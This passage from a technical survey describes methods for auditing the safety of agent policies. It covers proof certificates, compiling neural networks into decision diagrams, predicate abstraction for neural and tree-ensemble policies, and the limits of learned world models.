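Checking a certificate with BDDs requires a BDD package, which may have bugs. Eriksson and colleagues' planner and verifier both use the CUDD package, so the same bug could cause errors in both. A planner can avoid this by writing a proof in steps simple enough for a small, independent program to check.

In *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning*, Dold, Helmert and colleagues (2025) propose that planners record proofs in which each step is an inequality over yes/no variables, such as "2x + y + z ≥ 2", and follows from earlier inequalities by a few fixed rules. The certificate contains an invariant and three proofs, which show that the invariant holds at the start, that no action breaks it, and that no goal state satisfies it below a given cost. The verifier checks that the inequalities correctly encode the planning task and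 passes the three proofs to VeriPB, an existing proof checker. Dold and colleagues argue from a theoretical analysis, without measurements, that recording the proof slows the planner by at most a constant factor.

Auditors could use the cost limit to check how many faults it takes to reach an unsafe state. If each fault costs 1 and every other action costs 0, a certificate with a limit of 3 proves that the agent can't reach an unsafe state with fewer than three faults. Researchers have also begun to work on tasks where actions take time, as in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025).

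BDD operations can also produce step-by-step proofs, as in the program described in *Generating Extended Resolution Proofs with a BDD-Based SAT Solver* (2021). *Proof Generation for CDCL Solvers Using Gauss-Jordan Elimination* (2023) uses *trusted BDDs*, which carry a proof that every solution of the original formula is also in the diagram's set. When the program combines two trusted BDDs, it adds the steps that justify the result. If the result is the end point "no", the recorded steps prove that the original formula has no solution. An auditor could apply this method to the formula "S contains the current state, the policy allows the step, and S does not contain the next state". A proof that this formula has no solution establishes the second condition for an invariant, and the program that checks the proof doesn't need to support decision diagrams.

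Such proofs can become very long. Czerner and colleagues avoid sending a full proof by letting the verifier ask questions. Their method builds on *Making IP=PSPACE Practical* (2023) and works roughly as follows:

1. The developer's program sends a list of the BDD operations it performed and the results it claims, for example that two sets are equal.
2. Both sides turn each set into a polynomial, much as in the randomised equality test for d-DNNFs. Here the inputs of an "or" may overlap, so "x or y" becomes x + y − xy.
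3. The auditor's program picks random numbers for the variables and asks for the values of the polynomials.
4. It works back through the operations and checks that each value fits the values it came from, until it reaches single variables, which it can evaluate itself.

A false claim almost always leads to a contradiction. In the experiments, the chance of missing an error was at most about one in four million. The auditor's side took at most 3.6 seconds, while the developer's side took up to 15 minutes. Solving a problem and answering the questions took about twice as long as just solving the problem. The auditor's work grows with the number of operations, so an agent that needs a million rounds of search would still take a lot of work to check.

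iSMC can save memory by sending its queries in the opposite order, starting from the inputs. However, a dishonest program could then store the earlier queries and make up answers that fit. Czerner and colleagues consider this version reasonable if the developer's program may be faulty but isn't malicious. Auditors who can't rule out deliberate cheating should insist on the original order.

### What the auditor needs and has to trust

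With a valid certificate, the auditor does not have to trust the planner, its heuristics or the computer it ran on. But the certificate only proves a statement about formulas, and the developer usually writes those formulas. Some errors make the three conditions easier to meet:

| What the auditor needs | Error that a valid certificate can hide | A way to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| The policy and world model as formulas | The policy chooses an impossible action, so the model contains no next state and nothing can leave S | Test whether every state in S has a next state |
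| The meaning of each variable | d = 1 means "closed" in the model and "open" in the safety property | Translate a few known situations by hand |
| The starting states | No state satisfies the formula, so even the empty set passes | Ask a solver for an example |
| The unsafe set | The formula leaves out a dangerous situation | Test it on a list of known accidents |
| Any assumptions about which states can occur | An assumption rules out a real situation | Ask for a separate proof of each assumption |
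| The certificate and the program that checks it | A bug makes the program accept an invalid proof | Use a second checker or a formally verified one |

Assumptions need particular attention because the hardware competition's format lets a model include conditions that every state must satisfy, and the verifier accepts them without proof. If the robot's developer added "the robot is never outside with a vial" as an assumption, the safety proof would be trivial. Eriksson and colleagues are stricter with Trapper, a method that relies on pairs of facts being impossible. They require the certificate to prove that those pairs are impossible.

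The checker is usually much simpler than the program that searched for the proof, but the auditor still has to trust it. The hardware competition's checker relies on an ordinary SAT solver, and Froleyks and colleagues describe a fully verified checker as a future goal. Checkers with a formal proof of correctness already exist for SAT solvers' proofs, and Dold and colleagues describe VeriPB as formally verified too.

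A developer who does not want to disclose the policy can instead certify a rule that a separate program enforces, such as the block on leaving with a vial. With that rule, "r or (not h)" is an inductive invariant for every policy, so the auditor needs only the world model and the rule. The developer could also use a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. Czerner and colleagues cite recent work on such proofs for SAT problems and for the broader class of problems that includes model checking. The auditor would still need evidence that the hidden policy is the one the robot runs.

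## Policies held in neural networks

A policy learned by trial and error is usually a neural network, which is a long numerical calculation rather than a diagram or a list of rules. To check such a policy, an auditor can compile the network into a decision diagram and search for reachable states as before. Alternatively, the auditor can leave the network as it is, sort the states into groups, and use a solver to find which groups the policy can move between.

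A neural network consists of *neurons* arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers called weights, adds up the results and a constant, and applies an *activation function* to the sum. Each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. In a policy, the first layer receives the state and the last layer outputs a score for each action. The agent takes the action with the highest score.

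### A single neuron as a diagram

A neuron is a Boolean function if its inputs are 0 or 1 and its activation function is a step, which outputs 1 if the sum is at least zero and 0 otherwise. Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, give the example of a neuron that outputs 1 when

1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C ≥ 0.52.

The neuron needs only one of A and B to reach its threshold if C is 0, but needs both if C is 1. It therefore outputs the majority of A, B and "not C", which is the same function as "A + B − C ≥ 1". With the ordering A, B, C, the function's decision diagram has four decision nodes: one for A, two for B and one for C, which is reached only if A and B differ.

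The laboratory robot's policy also fits into neurons with weights of 1 and −1:

| Action | The policy chooses it when |
|---|---|
| open | −r − h − d ≥ 0 |
| enter | d − r − h ≥ 1 |
| take | r − h + d ≥ 2 |
| close | r + h + d ≥ 3 |

Each condition holds in exactly one state. In the other four states, all four neurons output 0 and the robot does nothing.

In a *binarised* network, the inputs and weights are all 1 or −1. An input times its weight is 1 if the two agree and −1 if they differ, so the weighted sum depends only on how many inputs agree with their weights. The neuron tests whether at least t of its n inputs agree. Its diagram counts the agreements and stops as soon as the answer is certain, which takes exactly t(n − t + 1) decision nodes under any ordering. A majority of three takes four nodes, and "at least 50 of 100" takes 2,550. The size is O(n²), as for other symmetric functions.

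With other weights, the diagram must track the sum so far. If the weights and the threshold are whole numbers whose absolute values add up to W, Shi and colleagues limit the diagram to O(nW) nodes. With arbitrary real weights, every combination of inputs may produce a different sum, and the limit rises to O(2^(n/2)). The exponent is n/2 because the first k inputs have only 2^k combinations, while the remaining n − k inputs can divide the sum into at most 2^(n−k) + 1 ranges, and the smaller of these two numbers peaks near k = n/2. For 100 inputs, 2^(n/2) is about 10^15. Shi and colleagues say that the algorithm usually does far better than this limit, but compiling a neuron is NP-hard, so a much better guarantee is unlikely.

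A developer can turn real weights into whole numbers by multiplying them all by a constant and dropping the remaining decimals. In the example above, multiplying by 100 changes only the scale. Dropping the decimals without multiplying first would leave "A − C ≥ 0", which is true when all three inputs are 0, although the original neuron outputs 0 for those inputs. If a developer rounds the weights for the analysis, the auditor should check that the agent runs with the same rounded weights.

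### Joining the layers

A neuron in the second layer also has a small diagram, but it tests the outputs of the first layer, and the auditor needs a diagram that tests the bits of the state. Suppose the first layer has ten neurons, each comparing 100 inputs with its own pattern of weights. After reading 50 inputs, a state-bit diagram for a second-layer neuron may have to keep track of ten counts, each between 0 and 50. These counts have up to 51^10 (about 10^17) combinations, more than the 2^50 (about 10^15) ways to set 50 bits. The small size of each neuron's diagram therefore gives no useful limit on the size of a diagram for the whole network.

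For some networks, no ordering helps. The shelf with n places and n boxes is an example, with one yes/no variable for each combination of a place and a box. A network can recognise the valid arrangements with 2n + 1 neurons in its first layer:

- One neuron for each place checks that it holds at least one box.
- One neuron for each box checks that it is in at least one place.
- One more neuron checks that at most n variables are 1.

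The output neuron checks that all of these conditions hold. For 40 boxes, the diagrams for the first 80 neurons have 40 nodes each, and the diagram for the last neuron has 63,960. But the whole network represents the set of all arrangements, and the diagram for that set grows exponentially under every variable ordering.

Shi and colleagues instead compile networks into sentential decision diagrams (SDDs), which can be exponentially smaller than BDDs. Their program turns each neuron into a small circuit and connects the circuits as the neurons are connected. It then works from the inputs to the output and builds each gate's SDD from the SDDs of its inputs. With the O(nW) method for single neurons, they compiled networks with hundreds of inputs. Earlier work with the real-weight method had reached only dozens. *Boosting-based Construction of BDDs for Linear Threshold Functions* (2023) also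 describes the older compilers as limited to small networks, and gives the running time of the real-weight method as O(n! × n × 2^(n/2)) if the program searches all orderings. With 20 inputs, n! alone is about 2.4 × 10^18.

Shih, Darwiche and Choi had a program learn a BDD for a binarised network. The program proposes a BDD, a SAT solver looks for an input on which the BDD and the network disagree, and the program corrects the BDD until no such input exists. The final BDD matches the network exactly in the region of inputs that the solver searched. The solver needs the network as a Boolean formula, and *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* presented the first exact formula for a deep network in 2018. In *BDD4BNN*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021) skip the learning step and translate each block of the network into conditions of the form "at least k of these variables are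 1", which they encode as BDDs.

*QVIP* (2022) proposes a different method for networks with slightly more precise weights. It describes the learning approach as limited in scale and says that diagrams can hardly work for networks whose numbers take several bits, because there are too many combinations.

Shi and colleagues measure the *robustness* of a network's decision by the smallest number of input bits that would have to change to reverse it. For the majority neuron, this number is two when A, B and "not C" all agree, which happens for two of the eight inputs, and one for the other six, so the average is 1.25. Deciding whether a decision has at least a given robustness is coNP-complete for Boolean functions in general, but takes linear time once the function is represented as a BDD. In a study of handwritten digits, Shi and colleagues found that two networks trained on the same data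 could both be very accurate and still differ greatly in robustness.

An auditor could use a compiled policy directly in the search for reachable states, since the diagram for "the policy chooses action a" is the function π_a that the search needs. If the action scores are weighted sums of the same hidden neurons, finding the highest score requires no new kind of calculation, because "a scores at least as high as b" is itself a threshold on a weighted sum. The policy chooses a if a scores at least as high as every other action, with some rule for ties.

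These compilers, however, were built to explain and test single decisions. It is hard to predict from their results how large the diagrams would become during a search, where a program combines the policy with the reachable set in every round. Most learned policies also use activation functions that output real numbers, so their hidden neurons are not Boolean functions.

### Sorting the states into groups

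Vinzent and colleagues check a policy without compiling it. Their method, *policy predicate abstraction*, starts from a list of conditions called predicates, such as "x = 7" or "x ≤ y". States that satisfy the same predicates form one group. The method records a move from group A to group B if, in at least one state in A, the policy chooses an action that leads to a state in B. It then searches forwards from every group that contains a starting state. If the search never reaches a group with an unsafe state, the policy is safe.

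Grouping states over-approximates what the agent can do. The search covers every real run, but it also follows some sequences of groups that match no real run, because the move into a group and the move out of it may rely on different states in that group.

We can try this on the laboratory robot with the simplified policy. If the only predicate is "the state is unsafe", one group contains only 011 and the other contains the remaining seven states. The policy can move from the large group to the unsafe one because it opens the door in 010, which leads to 011. But the robot starts in 000, where opening the door leads to 001, so this violation is *spurious*.

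To rule it out, we ask when opening the door leads to an unsafe state, and add the answer, "outside with a vial", as a second predicate. There are now three groups:

| Group | States | Where the policy can lead |
|---|---|---|
| not outside with a vial | 000, 001, 100, 101, 110, 111 | the same group |
| outside with a vial, door closed | 010 | the unsafe group |
| outside with a vial, door open (unsafe) | 011 | the same group |

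The robot starts in the first group and never leaves it, so the policy is safe. This group is the same six-state set used earlier as an inductive invariant.

To check whether a move from group A to group B is possible, the program uses an *SMT solver*, which works like a SAT solver but also handles arithmetic. The solver looks for a state s in A and a state s′ in B such that an action leads from s to s′ and the network chooses that action in s. The policies in these experiments use ReLU neurons, which output their sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Each neuron gives the solver two cases, so 128 neurons give up to 2^128 combinations.

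Vinzent and colleagues found that a general-purpose solver was far too slow for this. They got much better results with Marabou, a solver specialised for neural networks, although it treats whole numbers as real numbers. If Marabou finds no real-valued solution, there is no whole-number solution either. If it finds a solution with, say, 6.5 packages, the program runs Marabou again, once with "at most 6" and once with "at least 7", and continues this way until it finds a whole-number solution or rules one out.

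Each query contains one copy of the network, however long the agent's runs are, whereas bounded model checking needs a copy for every step. In the same experiments, bounded model checking had checked runs of at most six steps after 12 hours on a task with six blocks. A program that listed reachable states one by one ran out of its 4 gigabytes of memory on every task except a small racetrack, which it finished in less than a second.

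Using few predicates produces large groups, which make each question about the network hard to answer, while using many makes the number of groups explode. In their first study, Vinzent and colleagues picked the predicates by hand. On a sliding puzzle with eight tiles, they proved 4,839 of the 4,900 starting groups safe. Checking the world model with a fixed policy was sometimes faster than checking the model alone, even though it also required analysing the network.

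In that study, a run ends if the policy chooses an impossible action, which can hide violations. Later versions of the method can handle agents that pick the highest-scoring action among the possible ones. An auditor should check that the agent in use selects actions this way.

### Violations that exist only because of the network

*Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, 2023) automates the choice of predicates. The program starts with no predicates and looks for a path of groups to an unsafe state. It then checks, ignoring the policy, whether the same sequence of actions could lead from a starting state to an unsafe one. If not, it adds predicates by working backwards from the condition that failed, as in the robot example.

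A path can also be spurious because of the network's decisions. Suppose a truck that can carry up to ten packages is waiting at a bridge, and being on the bridge with more than five is unsafe. The truck starts with at most eight. Under the network's policy, it drives onto the bridge if it has five packages or fewer, and unloads one if it has six, seven or eight. With nine or ten it drives onto the bridge, perhaps because the training data included no such loads.

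If the predicates only distinguish "at most five" from "more than five", loads of six to ten form a single group. The solver finds a move from this group onto the bridge with a load of nine. Driving onto the bridge with seven packages is also physically possible, so the first check passes. But the network would never make that move because it unloads when it has seven packages.

Vinzent and colleagues tested two remedies:

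- *Witness splitting* compares the state where the network refused, with seven packages, to the state that the solver used, with nine. It adds the predicate "fewer than nine", which separates loads of six to eight from nine and ten. The policy is now provably safe, because the truck can't get from the first of these groups to the second.
- *Concretization exclusion* separates the state with seven packages from all others by adding "at most six" and "at least eight". Eight is then still in a group with nine and ten, so the program needs another round.

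Neither method finds the exact boundary between the states where the network drives and those where it unloads. But each round splits at least one group, and the number of states is finite, so the program eventually proves the policy safe or finds a real violation, though this may take too long in practice.

They tested the program on 27 policies for stacking blocks, solving the sliding puzzle and transporting packages across a bridge. Each network had two hidden layers, and each run had a limit of 12 hours. With witness splitting, the results were:

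| Neurons in each hidden layer | Proved safe | Violation found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| 32 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 64 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

The program reached a result for every policy with the smallest networks but for fewer of those with larger networks, even though the largest had only 128 hidden neurons. A policy's inputs also mattered. For a task with four blocks, checking a policy with 64 neurons per layer took 82 seconds if the network did not receive move costs as input, and about seven hours if it did.

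Witness splitting settled 20 policies. Concretization exclusion settled 17 but was often faster on easy tasks. The search order mattered more, as the program settled only 13 policies when it no longer gave priority to the groups that most resembled the unsafe states.

Vinzent and colleagues also encoded the networks for nuXmv, a general model checker, and tried several of its methods. None proved any policy safe, and nuXmv's version of IC3 did not finish on any of the 27. But nuXmv found violations in all six unsafe policies. Its fastest method was about 10 to 22 times as fast as policy predicate abstraction on three of them, and slower on the other three, which were transport policies. Each violation took at most four steps. An auditor who suspects that a policy is unsafe could therefore start with a general model checker, and turn to predicate abstraction if that finds no violation.

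### What a finished check provides

Policy predicate abstraction uses solvers rather than canonical diagrams. A completed check produces a list of predicates and a list of the groups of states that the search reached. These lists may differ between two versions of a policy even if the reachable states are the same, so an auditor can't compare versions as easily as with BDDs. The proof applies only to the given starting states, so a larger starting set requires a new search.

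If the check succeeds, the listed groups together form an inductive invariant that contains no unsafe state. An auditor could ask the developer for both lists and confirm this with a different solver. Each solver query would still involve one copy of the network, but the auditor would not have to repeat the search for suitable predicates.

### Policies made of decision trees

The grouping method works for any kind of policy if a solver can check the moves. *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Jain, Cascioli and colleagues, 2024) applies it to *tree ensembles*, which score each action by adding up the outputs of several decision trees. Each tree compares single variables with fixed values, so every path through it covers a simple box of states, such as "battery below 20 and x at least 5".

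Jain and colleagues use Veritas, a solver for tree ensembles that accepts only limits on single variables. The questions about moves also involve conditions such as "y − x = 3". To express such a condition, they add trees that subtract a penalty from an action's score in every state that violates it. The penalty is large enough that the action can't have the highest score there. For whole-number variables, they list every combination of values that violates the condition, which is practical as long as each condition involves only a few variables.

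The trees learned by imitating neural policies, and in most tasks they almost always chose the same actions as those policies. They were also equally good at reaching the goal. With one exception, they were faster to verify, often by orders of magnitude. Jain and colleagues proved some of them safe within seconds, while the checks of the corresponding neural policies ran out of time after 12 hours. nuXmv was much more competitive on trees than on neural networks and did better on some tasks, so part of the speedup comes from the trees themselves.

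One test used the Turtlebot 3, a small robot whose sensors measure distances to obstacles as real numbers. Earlier researchers had checked only whether the robot would drive into a wall directly in front of it. Jain and colleagues checked whether it would ever hit the wall when starting several steps away. For a safe neural policy, the verification time did not grow with the distance, because the program found the same small reason for safety each time.

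One neural policy was unsafe, but the decision trees trained to imitate it were safe because they turned away at the last step instead of driving into the wall. Jain and colleagues call this a coincidence, since nothing in the training rewarded it. A safe policy could also have an unsafe imitation, so an auditor has to check both.

### Limits on the probability of a violation

Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann (2026), in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, extended the method to violations that are possible but unlikely. The auditor sets a limit, such as 10%, and the program checks whether the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state can exceed that limit from any starting state. If the probabilities of an action's outcomes are unknown, the program assumes the worst case. Some earlier work, including a method that *Verified Probabilistic Policies*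 (2022) builds on, covered only runs of limited length.

A single path no longer proves a violation, because its probability may be below the limit. The program has to collect several paths whose probabilities add up to more than the limit, but these paths may not all be possible from the same starting state. Suppose the limit is 10%, and two paths with probabilities of 8% and 7% begin in the same group of states. Together they exceed the limit, but if each is possible only from a different starting state, no single starting state has a risk above 8%. The program must then add a predicate that separates the two starting states. As before, the network's decisions alone can also make a set of paths spurious.

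The program can narrow the upper and lower bounds on the highest risk by repeating the check with different limits. Vinzent and colleagues report that it found useful bounds in their experiments, and that handling probabilities added little to the time needed to build the groups. Established probabilistic model checkers solved almost none of the tasks, although the comparison used only simple encodings of the networks.

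### Networks made of logical formulas

Developers can also make a policy easier to verify by changing the network itself. *Formula Neural Networks as Action Policies in Safety-Critical Planning* (Putrich, Bauerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) tests networks whose hidden neurons are logical formulas. Each neuron joins some of its inputs with "and" or with "or", and the last layer scores each action by a weighted sum of the formulas that are true.

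They trained these networks to imitate ordinary neural policies on 26 tasks. *Classification* training teaches the network to choose the same action as its teacher, and *regression* training teaches it to give every action the same score. All but three tasks had at least 10^8 states, and the largest had at least 10^45. Each check could take up to 24 hours and 16 gigabytes of memory. The table shows the formula networks whose inputs were conditions from the world model, such as "y ≤ 5":

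| Policies | Average runs reaching the goal | Average runs reaching an unsafe state | Proved safe | Proved unsafe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary networks | 83% | 6% | 4 | 1 | 21 |
| Formula networks, classification | 82% | 5% | 1 | 11 | 14 |
| Formula networks, regression | 57% | 12% | 4 | 12 | 10 |

Verification finished for 12 and 16 of the formula networks, compared with five of the ordinary ones. Verifying the formula networks was also often at least ten times as fast. In one case, proving the replacement safe took 43 seconds, while checking the original took more than six hours. However, most verdicts were "unsafe". The formula networks yielded no more safety proofs than the ordinary ones when trained by regression, and fewer when trained by classification.

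When the inputs were yes/no variables, one for each possible value of each state variable, the formulas were several times as long. Verification then finished for only seven of the networks trained by classification and five of those trained by regression.

Putrich and colleagues suggest that regression produces safer policies because the network also learns how bad the rejected actions are. But formula networks can't always reproduce the scores accurately, and on some tasks they reached the goal much less often than their teachers.

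Putrich and colleagues ran the 21 undecided ordinary networks and found violations in 18, so most were not hard cases. Including the completed checks, four of the 26 networks are safe, 19 are unsafe and three remain undecided. An auditor should therefore run a policy many times before starting a computationally demanding proof. Formula networks are most useful for policies that pass these tests, and only if the developer is willing to deploy the formula network in place of the original. For the transport task, the check proved the regression-trained network safe although its teacher was unsafe.

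## World models learned from data

The researchers who checked neural policies used hand-written world models. A program can instead learn a world model from records of what happened after each action. The auditor then has to find out whether a search for reachable states can use the learned model, and whether the model accurately describes the agent's real environment.

### Models written as code

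A learned world model is easiest to check if it is a program. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026) describe the rules of a small world in plain language, and a language model writes a program that takes a state and an action and returns the next state. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, proposes that the language model instead work from an agent's observations and write its program in PRISM, a modelling language that probabilistic model checkers such as Storm can read.

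An auditor can turn such a program into a transition relation just as they would a list of actions. Counters need an upper limit to fit in a fixed number of bits, and the auditor should check that no run exceeds the limit. The set of unsafe states is easy to write down because the variables have names such as "queue length" or "door open".

### Models over learned yes/no features

Many agents receive camera images rather than named variables. Latplan, which Masataro Asai and Alex Fukunaga introduced in 2018, trains a neural network to compress each image into a short string of bits from which a second network can rebuild the image. It then learns how actions change the bits and gives the resulting model to an ordinary planner. Buser Say and Scott Sanner started with variables that already had meanings and learned only the transitions. They trained a binarised network to predict the next state,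 then translated the network into a formula for a SAT solver.

Both kinds of model are already Boolean, so a diagram can in principle store them exactly. If F_i is the network's prediction for bit i after action a, the transition relation is

T_a = (x1′ = F_1(x)) ∧ (x2′ = F_2(x)) ∧ … ∧ (xn′ = F_n(x)).

Each F_i is a compiled neural network, so it can be exponentially large, as a compiled policy can. Because the predictions share hidden neurons, most of them may depend on most of the current bits, so early quantification may not help much.

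Learned bits also have no predefined meaning. Suppose a network compresses images of the laboratory robot into three bits. The first is 1 when r and h differ, the second is d, and the third is r. The unsafe state 011 then has the code 110, which in the original encoding was the safe state where the robot ends up. The new code preserves all the information in the original, but nobody could write down the unsafe set just by looking at the bits.

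A network that keeps only the first two bits also loses information. The unsafe state 011 and the harmless state 101 then share the code 11. The robot passes through 101 on every run, so marking 11 as unsafe causes a false alarm, and marking it as safe makes the check useless because it would miss 011.

Model checkers normally rely on a *labelling function*, which lists the basic statements that are true in each state (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026, *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*). For learned bits, someone has to build this function, for example by training a classifier on images that people have labelled "safe" or "unsafe". *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes safety requirements of this kind, in which a logical formula contains neural networks that link human concepts to physical states. If the classifier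 misses an unsafe situation, the proof won't catch it. An auditor can reduce this risk by treating every code that the classifier labels with low confidence as unsafe, but this produces more false alarms.

Comparing two versions of an agent also becomes less reliable. If a change in lighting gives the same situation a different code, two versions can reach the same situations and still have different diagrams.

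### Models over continuous variables

Other learned models predict real numbers, such as positions and speeds. In *Reward Potentials for Planning with Learned Neural Network Transition Models*, Say, Sanner and Thiébaux (2019) plan with a ReLU network that predicts the next state. They chain one copy of the network per time step and give each neuron in each copy a yes/no variable for whether it is active, so 200 neurons and 50 steps require 10,000 such variables. A solver for linear inequalities then searches for the best plan. An auditor could use the same encoding to search for a run that reaches an unsafe state, but, like bounded model checking, it covers only a fixed number of steps.

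To use a decision diagram, the auditor has to divide the continuous space into cells and number them in binary. Cell B counts as a possible successor of cell A if any state in A could lead into B, and a cell counts as unsafe if any state in it is unsafe. This over-approximates the continuous model, so if the cell model is safe, the continuous model is too.

Cells that are too large cause false alarms. Suppose a walking robot takes strides of exactly 1.5 metres along a corridor and must not step on a wet patch between 2 and 3 metres. If it starts within the first half-metre, its next step lands between 1.5 and 2 metres and the one after that between 3 and 3.5, so it misses the patch. But with cells one metre long, the start region expands to the whole cell from 0 to 1 metre, and the next step then covers 1.5 to 2.5 metres, which overlaps the patch. Half-metre cells remove the false alarm.

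Smaller cells are more numerous, and six variables with 128 intervals each give 2^42 cells, or about 4.4 trillion. A diagram with 42 binary variables may store a set of these cells easily, but a program first has to work out which cells lead to which, and the network doesn't provide a formula for these transitions that a diagram can use directly.

Unsafe states are easy to name if the variables are physical quantities. Many neural world models instead use long vectors of learned numbers, which raise the same labelling problem as learned bits.

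### When a proof about the model covers the world

Let m(w) be the model state that corresponds to a real situation w. A proof that the model is safe also covers the real system if three conditions hold:

1. For every real starting situation w, m(w) is a starting state of the model.
2. For every real step from w to w′, the pair (m(w), m(w′)) is in the closed-loop transition relation.
3. For every real situation w that is unsafe, m(w) is in the unsafe set.

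The first two conditions apply to any world model and keep m(w) inside the reachable set throughout every real run. The third ensures that the check finds an overlap if any of these situations is unsafe. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly require a world model to cover, and where feasible over-approximate, every future effect that matters to the safety requirement.

The second condition depends on the policy's input. If the policy takes the full camera image and the model records only a short code, the policy may choose different actions for two images with the same code. The transition relation must then contain the results of both actions.

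This condition can fail in the laboratory robot example. Suppose the door sometimes hits the robot as it closes, pushes it out of the lab with its vial and then swings open again, so that the real system can step from 111 to 011. The robot happened to stay inside in all 300 closings the developer recorded. A program that learns from these records will predict that closing the door in 111 always leads to 110. The search then finds the same five reachable states as before, and the check passes even though the robot is unsafe.

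If 300 recorded closings include no accident, the 95% upper bound on the accident rate is still about 1%, by the same calculation as for clean test runs. At that rate, a robot that fetches 20 vials a day would have at least one accident on 18% of days. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million closings without an accident. Even then, the bound would hold only if later closings resemble the recorded ones, and they might not after the hinge wears out.

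The bound also covers only one state-action pair. Keeping 95% confidence overall for 1,000 pairs takes about 985 clean trials of each, or almost a million in total.

Data alone can't prove the second condition, because an outcome that never appeared in the records may still be possible. If the auditor allowed every outcome that the data did not rule out, closing the door could lead to any of the eight states, and almost no policy would pass. Learned models avoid this by relying on general assumptions, such as "closing the door changes only the door", which is false in this example. Data can refute such assumptions but can't prove them, so an auditor should ask the developer to list them and have someone who knows the equipment review them.

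The developer could also include the uncertainty in the model by adding the step from 111 to 011 with a probability of up to 1%. The check would then show, with 95% confidence, that the risk is at most 1% per vial, but it would no longer show that the robot is safe.

### How errors add up over a run

Suppose the model's prediction of the next step is wrong with probability at most ε, whatever state the system is in and whatever happened before. The chance that the first prediction is right is at least 1 − ε. If it is right, the chance that the second is right as well is again at least 1 − ε, and so on. All T predictions are therefore right with probability at least (1 − ε)^T. In that case the real run is also a run of the model, so if the model is safe, the run is too. The probability of a violation within T steps is therefore at most

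1 − (1 − ε)^T.

For ε = 0.001, the risk is 9.5% over T = 100 steps and 63% over 1,000 steps. To keep it below 1% over 100 steps, ε has to be about 0.0001.

A similar bound applies if the model itself gives probabilities. Here ε is the largest difference between the probabilities the model and the real system give to any set of next states. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) proves that after H steps this difference is at most the smaller of Hε and 1. If the model puts the risk of a violation after 100 steps at 2% and ε is 0.001, the real risk is at most 12%.

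Developers may instead quote a bound on the error in an agent's expected total reward. The standard result is the *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh proved in 2002. According to *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), its bound grows with the square of the number of steps that effectively count towards the total. An early mistake can affect the reward at every later step, which is one reason some researchers simulate fewer than ten steps at a time. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) shows that such bounds overstate how errors build up over time and can become too loose to be informative. It gives a tight bound that grows less than proportionally with the model's error.

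### Why test error does not supply ε

Developers usually report a model's average error on a set of test records, but the formula needs a limit on the error that holds in every state the agent can reach. Suppose a test set contains 100,000 steps, and the robot takes a vial in 100 of them. A model that is wrong about those 100 steps and right about the rest has an average error of 0.1%. With ε = 0.001, the formula would limit the risk for a four-step run to 0.4%. But this policy takes a vial on every run, so the model makes an error on every run.

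The test records also depend on the policy that was running when they were collected. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* gives a bound with one term for the model's error and another for how far the new policy departs from the old one. A model can therefore be accurate under the old policy but unreliable under a new one that visits different states.

Planning makes this worse, because a planner searches for plans that the model rates highly, including those it overrates. Suppose a planner compares 1,000 bad plans, and each has a 0.1% chance that the model mistakenly rates it as excellent. If these mistakes are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one bad plan looks excellent, and the planner will choose it. Delgrange gives the example of a warehouse delivery robot that has trained mostly in the main corridor. It finds a shortcut that its model predicts to be safe,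 but its training data did not include the forklifts that drive there.

*Predict the Reward, Not the World* shows that if the model's error is at most ε for *every* candidate plan, the plan with the highest predicted value has a true value at most 2ε below that of the best plan. A bound on only the average error over plans does not guarantee this.

### Testing whether a model has learned the states

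Researchers can test how well a learning method recovers a world whose rules they already know. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) does this for transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. The transformers read a sequence of moves and predict the next one. The true world is a finite automaton, which means that it has a finite number of states and each legal move from a state leads to one fixed next state.

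Counting how often a model predicts a legal move can be a misleading test of what it has learned. Vafa and colleagues show this with a version of Connect Four in which play continues until the board is full. A model that ignores the board and gives each of the seven columns the same probability can predict an illegal move only when a column is full. On a board with 1,000 rows, its predictions are legal in more than 99% of states.

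They propose two other tests, based on the Myhill-Nerode theorem. In the smallest automaton for a set of rules, for any two different states, some sequence of moves is legal from one but not from the other. The shortest such sequence may be many moves long.

- The *compression* test takes two histories that lead to the same state and asks whether the model allows the same continuations after both.
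- The *distinction* test takes two histories that lead to different states and asks whether the model finds the continuations that tell them apart. *Precision* is the share of the model's distinctions that are real, and *recall* is the share of real distinctions that the model finds.

One study trained transformers on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The training routes included shortest paths, shortest paths on a map with slightly altered distances, and random walks.

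| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 10% | 35% | 20% |
| Shortest paths, altered distances | 100% | 5% | 37% | 24% |
| Random walks | 100% | 50% | 99% | 100% |

The figures for legal turns are rounded, and no model was perfect. The first model found the true shortest path for 97% of new journeys but usually failed to recognise when two routes had led to the same place. The map that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from the random-walk model's routes contained streets with impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist.

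Because of these errors, the share of valid routes from the shortest-path model fell from 99% to 66% when an adversary forced a detour at 1% of turns, and to 6% when it did so at 10% of turns. The random-walk model was much more robust, probably because its training data covered more of the situations that follow a wrong turn. Two models of the board game Othello showed the same pattern. The one trained on synthetic games did well on the new tests, while the one trained on championship games did badly. Records of skilled behaviour may therefore be a poor basis for a world model, because experts rarely get into unusual states.

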